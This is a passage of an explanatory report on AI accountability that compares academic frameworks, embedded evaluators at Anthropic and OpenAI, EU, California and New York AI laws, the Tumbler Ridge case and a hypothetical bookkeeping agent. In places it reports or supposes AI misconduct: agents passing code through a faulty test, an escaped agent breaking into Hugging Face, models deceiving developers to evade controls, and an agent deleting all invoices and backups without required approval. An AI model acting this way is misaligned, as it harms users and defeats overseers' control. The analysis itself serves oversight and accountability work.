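Neither Vaid nor Google tested whether penalties deter people. Developers, deployers and users have money, reputations and plans to protect, so a fine can deter a company, and losing an account can deter a user, if the penalty is likely enough and outweighs the gain from the violation. An agent ignoring a teammate's penalty does not show that its developer would ignore a fine.

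Penalizing people can also change how models behave. In Vaid's experiments, whoever ran the system chose the faulty test and decided to accept any code that passed it. Making deployers pay for the resulting damage would give them a reason to add hidden tests, which no penalty on the agents would do. Unlike retraining the model, a fine or a claim for damages can also compensate a customer who relied on the faulty code.

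Companies can also respond to penalties by hiding evidence. If a regulator fined developers for every violation in their logs, the cheapest response might be to log less. The audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues avoids this because anyone who fails to log an action can't justify it. A regulator could similarly make the penalty for a missing record at least as large as the penalty for the violation it might have revealed.

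## Who receives the account, and other ways of classifying accountability

A hospital could keep its break-glass log for its own managers, for a regulator, or for the patients whose files doctors open. The four dimensions of the 2012 classification barely distinguish these arrangements. They can describe who reads the log, but not whether that reader has a right to see it, can demand an explanation from the doctor, or could lose access if the hospital decided to withdraw it. Political scientists start from these questions, so their classifications are quite different.

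### Actors and forums

In 2007, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, describes the process in three stages:

1. The actor tells the forum what they did, how they did it and what came of it.
2. The forum questions the actor about gaps in the information, or about whether the conduct was legitimate.
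3. The forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

The forum can be one person, an organisation or the general public, and the actor's obligation can be formal or informal. If a disciplinary board questions a doctor about a suspicious emergency, the doctor is the actor and the board is the forum. Bovens's definition, like Mulgan's, excludes the case of the dishonest bidder who silently loses in an auction, because no forum is involved.

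In the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition, the recipient can demand an account at any time, while Bovens expects the actor to keep the forum informed. Lindberg's definition also includes penalties for refusing to explain, but not for the conduct itself. A doctor who freely admitted to reading an ex-spouse's file would have given the required account, so the hospital would need some other authority, such as the employment contract, to punish the snooping.

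Psychologists study whether people feel accountable, which requires only that they believe someone might evaluate their actions. If a tax agency promised random audits but never carried any out, taxpayers would feel accountable until they found out. Their belief may deter fraud, but the agency would miss any fraud that an audit would have uncovered.

### Many actors, many forums

In 2020, Maranke Wieringa used Bovens's model to review the literature on algorithmic accountability. The resulting definition, which *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) quotes in full, describes a "networked account". Developers, decision-makers and users each have to justify their part in the system throughout its life, and they may answer to different forums inside or outside the organisation. An account can be modular, covering one part of the system, or integral, covering all of it.

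In the case of the bank whose AI assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage, the company that trained the model might answer to the bank for its training data, and the bank's product team might answer to a risk committee for the assistant's instructions. Both of these modular accounts could be satisfactory even though the advice was bad. If no court or ombudsman can make the bank answer for the whole system, the customer may receive no account, even though everyone involved has accounted to someone else.

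Wieringa also distinguishes accountability from transparency. Publishing a program's code lets people examine it for themselves, while an account requires somebody to explain to them how it works and why. Kroll illustrates the limits of transparency with a computerised lottery. Even if the code is simple, correct and public, the operator could run it a million times and announce the draw that picked their preferred winner. Reading the code would not expose this, so someone has to make the operator prove that there was only one draw.

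### The Karlsruhe review

*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) is a broader review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In July 2023, the researchers searched five databases and found 880 articles that mentioned both AI and accountability in the title, abstract or keywords. They dropped 775 after reading the titles and abstracts, more than half of them because accountability was not a key topic. They dropped another 38 after reading the full text.

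In the remaining 67 articles, they marked 584 passages. Of these, 159 dealt with things that make accountability easier, such as audits, logs and staff training. The other 425 fell under six themes, which the researchers divided into 13 dimensions:

| Theme | Dimensions | Passages | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what starts the process | Errors and biases; harmful consequences; breaches of law or contract | 52 | 36 |
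| Entity: who is accountable | Individuals; organisations; algorithms | 182 | 51 |
| Situation: where the problem arose | The AI system's life cycle | 29 | 19 |
| Forum: who receives the account | Individuals; organisations | 55 | 27 |
| Criteria: how the forum judges | Laws; ethical standards | 69 | 41 |
| Sanctions: what follows | Punishment; redress | 38 | 24 |

The 67 articles contain more than three times as many passages on who should be accountable as on who should receive the account (the forum), and 40 of the articles have no passages on the forum. Computer scientists are therefore not the only ones who neglect it.

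Algorithms appear in the table because researchers debate whether an AI system could be accountable. Most of the studies conclude that it cannot be under current law because it is not a legal person, so the people and organisations behind it are accountable instead.

Redress means making things right for the victim, for example through compensation or an apology. The "action" dimension of the computing scheme could include it, but most work on that dimension concerns punishment. A $10,000 fine and a $10,000 payment to the patient cost a snooping doctor the same, so they deter equally well, but only the payment helps the patient.

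Nguyen and colleagues consolidated 20 themes of their own into the six, which they took from a 1987 classification by Day and Klein. The review therefore shows that research on AI accountability fits these headings, but other headings might have fit too. The search would also have missed security papers that do not mention AI, and the researchers excluded some articles because they mainly proposed technical systems. This may be why logs, which are central to the computing scheme, appear only among the aids to accountability.

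### Kroll's three senses

Kroll finds that people use the word "accountability" in three main senses. The simplest is keeping records of what a system did so that someone can review them. The second is responsibility, which connects an outcome to a person or organisation that has to answer for it. The most abstract is normative fidelity, or whether the system respects the moral, legal and political norms that apply to it.

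One of Kroll's examples shows that a system can meet one of the three without meeting the others. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital's rules sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients, and the model had learned from those results. A perfect log would have recorded the low scores accurately. Establishing responsibility would require finding out how the scores arose and who should have noticed the problem. Normative fidelity raises the further question of whether a hospital should use such scores to decide who gets a bed.

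Kroll bases responsibility on causation, fault or duty, but someone can have a duty without having to answer to anyone for it. A judge's duty to instruct the jury does not by itself make the judge accountable to anyone, but a higher court's power to review the trial does. Paying for damage is also different from accounting for it. The European Space Agency was clearly liable for the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, even though the inquiry could not attribute the failure to any one person or team.

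Kroll warns that unused records achieve little, and holds records that are used to a stricter condition. Their accuracy and integrity must be evident both to the overseer and to everyone who relies on the overseer's judgment. If a hospital board privately checks a log and announces that all is well, the log's reliability may be evident to the board but not to the people who rely on its judgment.

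### Comparing the schemes

The schemes overlap most on standards and consequences:

| Question | Four dimensions | Actor and forum (Bovens, Wieringa) | Karlsruhe themes (Nguyen and colleagues) | Three senses (Kroll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do people make records? | Time | Gap in Bovens; Wieringa adds life-cycle stages | Situation, in part | Recordkeeping |
| What counts as wrong? | Goals | Left to the forum | Trigger and criteria | Normative fidelity |
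| What does anyone learn? | Information | The actor's account and answers | Gap: records are only an aid | Recordkeeping |
| Who has to answer? | Information, in part | Actor | Entity | Responsibility |
| What follows? | Action | Judgment and consequences | Sanctions | Responsibility |
| Who can demand answers? | **Gap** | Forum | Forum | The overseer |
| By what right? | **Gap** | The actor's obligation | Criteria, in part | Duty, in part |

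The advantage of the computing scheme is that engineers can test a design against it before anyone uses the system. They can check whether a log has a field for approvals, whether outsiders keep copies of the hashes, and whether a judge could ever blame an innocent party. Software can't prove that a forum will be able to question a company, because that depends on laws, contracts and money. But without good records, a forum has to rely mostly on the actor's own story.

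The social schemes show whether anyone has the power to demand answers. A company could have tamper-evident logs, precise rules and a reliable way to attribute every action, and still be the only one allowed to see the results. This arrangement would rate highly under the computing scheme, but Bovens would first ask who outside the company can request the log.

### Testing a design against a definition

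Kacianka's paper draws the social definitions as causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what, to try to make them testable too. In Lindberg's definition, one arrow runs from a person's action to the outcome, perhaps through a machine, and another from the action to whoever receives the account. A designer picks an event, lists the people who might have to answer for it, chooses a definition, and checks whether the system contains that definition's causal pattern. If it doesn't, the designer changes the system.

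The example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dimly lit road. The software repeatedly misclassified her, the safety driver was distracted, and Uber had turned off the collision-avoidance system that Volvo had built into the car. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* gives two simple formulas for how such a car might decide to change course:

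- Change = brake or software or driver
- Change = (brake and software) or driver

Suppose that Volvo's system detects the pedestrian, but Uber's software and the driver do not react. A car that follows the first formula changes course, but one that follows the second carries on because its emergency brake needs the software's agreement. Whoever chose that design should answer for that choice. If the driver had no working controls, neither formula would include the driver, and it would be unfair to hold them accountable for failing to steer. This check is useful because, as Kroll notes, people often blame accidents with autonomous systems on "human error" even when the human had little control.

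The diagrams can show that information reaches the recipient of the account (the forum), but not whether the forum has the power to act on it. Lindberg's pattern has no arrows leading away from the forum, because Kacianka treats everything the forum does, such as investigating an accident, as part of the society around the system.

Kacianka also argues that the meaning of accountability depends on context. For an online game, it may be enough if players believe that someone checks for cheating, while a doctor accused of snooping should get a hearing. Lindberg identified twelve subtypes of accountability and warned that findings about one may not hold for another. In Kacianka's view, computer scientists should offer ways to implement any definition and leave the debate over definitions to social scientists.

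An earlier paper, *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018), criticised technical work for building systems around a single interpretation of accountability. It also objected that many studies, including those of Feigenbaum and colleagues, mostly identify what caused an outcome, which is often not enough because nobody can reasonably punish a machine. This objection applies better to PeerReview, which traces faults to computers, than to Feigenbaum's framework, where the violator can be a person and the doctor faces professional penalties.

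Leaving the definition of accountability open lets an organisation choose one it already meets. In the Uber case, according to *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, one formally sound definition makes Uber accountable and another makes the driver accountable, and only a shared definition would settle which of them is. Uber would presumably prefer the definition that makes the driver accountable. Kacianka is right that engineers have to build for different settings, but this makes it more important to decide first who is owed the account, and to give them a say in the definition.

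### Outside assessors at AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In the terms of the computing scheme, outside assessors were checking for the right violations, but too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, which testing the model does not cover.

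In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

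OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use.
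- Transluce has a six-week pilot on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

The terms differ mainly in how much the assessors can see and how the company can limit what they publish:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | What their agreed scope covers |
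| What they may publish | Their own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Their own findings; Apollo Research may also explain the limits on its work |
| What the company may redact or delay | It may require redactions in predefined categories, but may not veto publication | It may redact confidential information and request delays |
| What they may compel by law | Nothing | Nothing |

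Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This right is valuable because readers can at least learn when METR disagrees with a redaction.

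OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of credible assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

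Bovens's model is most informative about that last point, which applies to both companies. METR gets plenty of information from Anthropic, can question its staff and can publish a judgment. But it cannot fine the company or stop a release, so any consequences have to come from customers, investors or governments that read its reports. Its access also depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors do not need the bank's consent.

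*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes for this reason that it is not. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism, but METR still has an incentive to maintain good relations with a company that can end the arrangement. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

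Money can create a similar incentive. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR took no payment for its latest assessment of Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models.

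### A report that outsiders cannot check

That assessment, published on 5 November, tested the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

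Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports dealt with different subjects, and the speed of a company's research is more useful to its competitors than most safety findings are. Outsiders may therefore get the least evidence on commercially sensitive questions.

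On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee that scrutinises business and technology, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report. In the reply, White (2026) said that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The arrangement meets only half of Kroll's condition, because METR could check the evidence but people relying on its judgment cannot.

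The committee has the opposite problem from METR, because it represents the public but has not seen the evidence. Byrne (2026) replied to the refusal the same day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request weakens Anthropic's commercial argument, which is mainly a reason not to publish the information. To justify withholding it from the committee as well, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak it or that Parliament has no legitimate reason to see it.

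## AI laws and company practice compared on the four dimensions

METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. A law can go further by requiring companies to keep certain records, report certain incidents and answer a regulator's questions. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws for AI, but many of the duties had not taken effect by 5 December 2026. AI companies also have their own rules, which bind everyone who uses their models.

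### What is in force in December 2026

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its most demanding rules are for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls the safety of a lift. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

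| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU: ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU: logs for high-risk systems (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
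| EU: incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the rules above apply |
| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has an odd status because of how the EU postponed the other rules. The amendment delayed the sections that define high-risk systems and set out their duties, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. An annotated copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, still gives its start date as 2 August 2026. Read literally, the law already requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a regulator would struggle to enforce this because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

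Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a developer has sold even one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption helps a lift maker more than a company that retrains its hiring software every few months, though much depends on which changes count as significant.

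### Logs, incident reports and fines in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people recognise when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help them monitor it after its sale. The developer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The software vendor Flux Point Studios gives the same minimum for deployers.

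For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields a log needs or how to protect it from the company that keeps it. A hiring system could probably comply with a log that has no field for a manager's approval. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a rejected applicant learns of possible discrimination after eight months, the employer may have lawfully deleted the evidence.

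Developers also have to report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* quotes the definition, which covers malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

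The general deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days after the developer or deployer becomes aware of it, but the European Commission's *Article 73* shortens this to two days for critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements. The limit is ten days if the system may have caused a death, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Within these limits, a developer has to report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so it cannot wait for the proof that a finding of blame would need.

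Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a deployer who cannot reach the developer within 24 hours must take over the developer's duties, and that the authority that receives the report must act within seven days. Under the Commission's draft guidance, companies in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would report only fundamental rights violations under the AI Act and everything else under their sector's own rules.

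Article 55 applies to models rather than to finished systems. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Of the EU's two reporting duties, only the one in Article 55 clearly had practical effect in December 2026.

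The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, which would include the leading companies' own chatbots. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain it, or to preserve documents. It can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Before it finds a violation, it must send the company its preliminary findings and respect the company's right to a defence. It must then publish the decision, with the company's name and any penalty. These powers make the AI Office a complete forum in Bovens's terms.

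The largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, are for prohibited uses, including the sexual images banned this month. Most other violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading a regulator carries up to €7.5 million or 1%. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures. The AI Office can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to cooperate. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €5 million for each day it withholds a document.

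### California and New York

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the records it requires date from before a model's release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require logs of what a model does in use.

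Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

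A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Lawful federal government activity does not count.

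The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow these definitions are. It caused no known injuries and no billion-dollar loss. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it under SB 53 only if the escaped agent had deceived the company to get around its controls and thereby increased catastrophic risk. That fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone has been hurt or lost property.

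The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Like the reason a doctor gives for emergency access, the report comes from the party whose conduct is in question, and the law does not require the developer to attach logs.

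The law bars employers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage these risks and report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. Such an employee may be the only person outside the chain of command who knows that an incident has gone unreported.

The public learns much less. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. So few companies train frontier models that any detailed description might identify the developer, which gives officials a reason to keep the summary vague.

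The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. By the 2011 definition, it would not be accountable for this duty unless some other penalty applied.

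Large developers can also face a penalty for breaking their own published framework. This makes their voluntary safety commitments enforceable, so a vague commitment is safer for a developer than a precise one. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish their reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now have the same revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's list of contents for incident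 reports, as quoted by IRMI, matches California's. IRMI also notes that victims cannot sue under the act.

New York will be stricter in two respects. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so it could specify what a report must contain without a new law.

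Federal law could override both states' laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, the National Law Review reports. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but Congress can. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California can also let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

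European fines can be far larger than American ones. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, a fine of 3% is about $1.1 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million equals about 14 minutes of revenue. A company that reports late in California may commit several violations, and bad publicity may cost it more than the fine. But if hiding an incident protects a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the state's penalty alone will not deter the company, even if discovery is certain.

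### How companies enforce their usage policies

An AI company writes the rules for its users, keeps the records, investigates violations and judges them. Its records are mainly users' conversations. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's consumer privacy terms allowed it to keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years, and the scores its detectors had given them for up to seven. Both limits are much longer than the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems.

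OpenAI finds violations with automated tools and human investigators, according to a statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The investigators are needed because most automated alarms about rare violations are false. The company identifies an account, which may not lead to a real name. It can then warn the user, close the account or tell the police.

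OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on selected cases of misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. An outsider cannot use that figure to judge how likely a violator is to get caught, because it does not show how many accounts OpenAI closed, how many closures were mistakes, or how much misuse the company missed.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

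DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for reporting. According to Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*, that threshold was "an imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it avoided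 reporting people too readily because a police visit can be distressing.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. British Columbia's government says that OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the shooting, as previously arranged, but did not mention its concerns about the shooter, and that it asked the province for an RCMP contact the next day.

The first three parts of the mechanism worked. OpenAI had a record, detected a violation of its policy and linked it to an account months before the attack. The fourth, action, failed because expulsion works only if the violator cannot return, and the shooter had a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the RCMP announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts had not detected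 her.

The referral threshold also had a foreseeable weakness, because it excluded credible threats that were not imminent, which are the ones the police have the most time to act on. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly in June. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026), OpenAI had changed its policy by 26 February and said it would have sent the messages to the police under the new version.

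A lower threshold would send the police more false alarms. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and ten of the owners would go on to attack someone. If it referred all 10,000, the police would receive the names of 9,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. If reviewers could recognise nine of the ten future attackers and clear 95% of the others, about 510 referrals would remain. Most would still be false alarms, but the police can check them against information the company lacks, such as earlier visits to the address or guns in the home. This is a good argument for dropping the word "imminent" while keeping human review and a test of credibility.

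The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Several other bodies have since tried to obtain an account or impose consequences:

- Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in one week around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). They argue that OpenAI should have told the police.
- British Columbia's government was planning legal action of its own in July, as reported by Strickland (2026), in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.
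- The province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).
- The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

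The courts will have to consider what would have happened if OpenAI had called the police in June. If officers would have taken away the guns, the lack of a call may have been decisive. If they would have visited, found no grounds to act and left, a call would have made no difference, though OpenAI might still have breached a duty.

Neither American law would have required the call, even if the attack had happened in the United States. The number of dead and injured did not meet California's threshold of more than 50, and a user discussing violence with a chatbot does not fit any of the four kinds of incident. The European reporting duties apply only after harm has happened. These laws mostly cover what AI systems do and how their developers manage the risks, so they largely do not cover what a developer knows about a dangerous customer.

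### The regimes side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Company usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Partly; most high-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes | From January 2027 | Yes |
| **Time:** when are records made? | Before release and, for high-risk systems, during operation | Mostly before release, then after an incident | As in California | During use |
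| **Goals:** which violations? | Serious incidents, prohibited uses and missing records | Catastrophic incidents, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework | Similar to California | Misuse by users |
| **Reporting deadline** | 2 to 15 days (Article 73); without undue delay (Article 55) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| **Information:** who learns what? | Regulators receive the reports; the AI Office publishes its decisions with names | The state receives the reports; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary | The state receives the reports | The company sees the account and its conversations; the public sees selected cases |
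| **Action:** what can follow? | Fines of up to 7% of turnover, daily penalties, orders to withdraw a system | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | A warning, a ban or referral to the police |

Most penalties in the three laws apply when a company fails to keep a record, make a report or follow a procedure. They do not compensate anyone for harm. Someone who has lost money because of an AI system therefore has to seek compensation elsewhere, as the following case shows.

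### An agent deletes a customer's data

A bakery in the EU subscribes to an online bookkeeping service, whose AI agent runs on a model from a large American developer. In December 2026, the bakery's owner asks the agent to delete duplicate invoices. The service has instructed the agent to get approval before deleting anything, but the agent deletes every invoice and the backup without asking. Reconstructing the accounts costs the bakery the equivalent of $40,000.

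Three parties each hold part of the evidence. The owner can show what was in the accounts, perhaps from old emails. The bookkeeping service may have a log of the request and the agent's actions, and the model's developer may have the text the model received and produced. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that responsibility for agents is similarly spread over developers, deployers and cloud providers, and that none of them alone can make an agent safe.

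| Regime | Which records must exist? | Is it a reportable violation? | Who is identified? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No log of the agent's actions, because bookkeeping is not a high-risk use | Not under Article 73; under Article 55 only if the harm is "serious", which is doubtful | Nobody, unless a regulator investigates | Probably nothing |
| California SB 53 | The developer's framework and its summary of the model's risks | No: nobody was hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion | Nobody | Nothing |
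| New York RAISE Act | None yet | Not in force; from January, almost certainly no | Nobody | Nothing |
| Company rules | Whatever the service and the developer chose to keep | The owner broke no rule, but the agent did | The service can find the session; the developer can find the service's account | The service can restrict the agent, and the developer can retrain the model |

Older laws are more useful here. If the invoices contained customers' names and addresses, their loss is a personal-data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The bakery would have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put those customers at risk. The bakery can also claim its $40,000 from the bookkeeping service under their contract, unless it excludes such losses. The EU's 2024 product-liability directive counts destroyed data as damage only if the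 data had no professional use.

The answers would be different if the agent worked for a recruitment service in 2028 and deleted job applications. Hiring is a high-risk use, so for a newly launched system the developer and the deployer would each have to keep the logs they controlled for at least six months. If the deletion breached the applicants' data-protection rights, or if a regulator considered it serious harm to property, the system's developer would have 15 days to report it. The report would go to a national authority instead of the AI Office, because different companies made the system and the model. If the developer failed to report, it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, but the applicants would receive none of the money.

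If the same fault wiped the accounts of many bakeries at once, the losses would exceed California's $1 billion threshold only if it hit more than 25,000 of them, at $40,000 each. The incident would still count only if the agent had also done one of the three things on the law's list, and misunderstanding the word "duplicate" is not one of them. The state might argue that an agent that skipped a required approval had evaded its user's control, but the developer could reply that the agent had made a mistake. A log showing whether the approval rule was in the agent's input when it acted would help to settle the argument, but SB 53 does not require such a log.

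Finally, suppose a dismissed employee used the owner's password to order the deletion. The service could close the account because a user broke the rules, but that would punish the bakery unless someone checked who had logged in. The deletion would not have met the threshold OpenAI applied in 2025 for reporting a user to the police, because nobody was in physical danger. The owner would have to go to the police, and should first ask the bookkeeping service to preserve its log, since the AI Act does not require the service to keep one.
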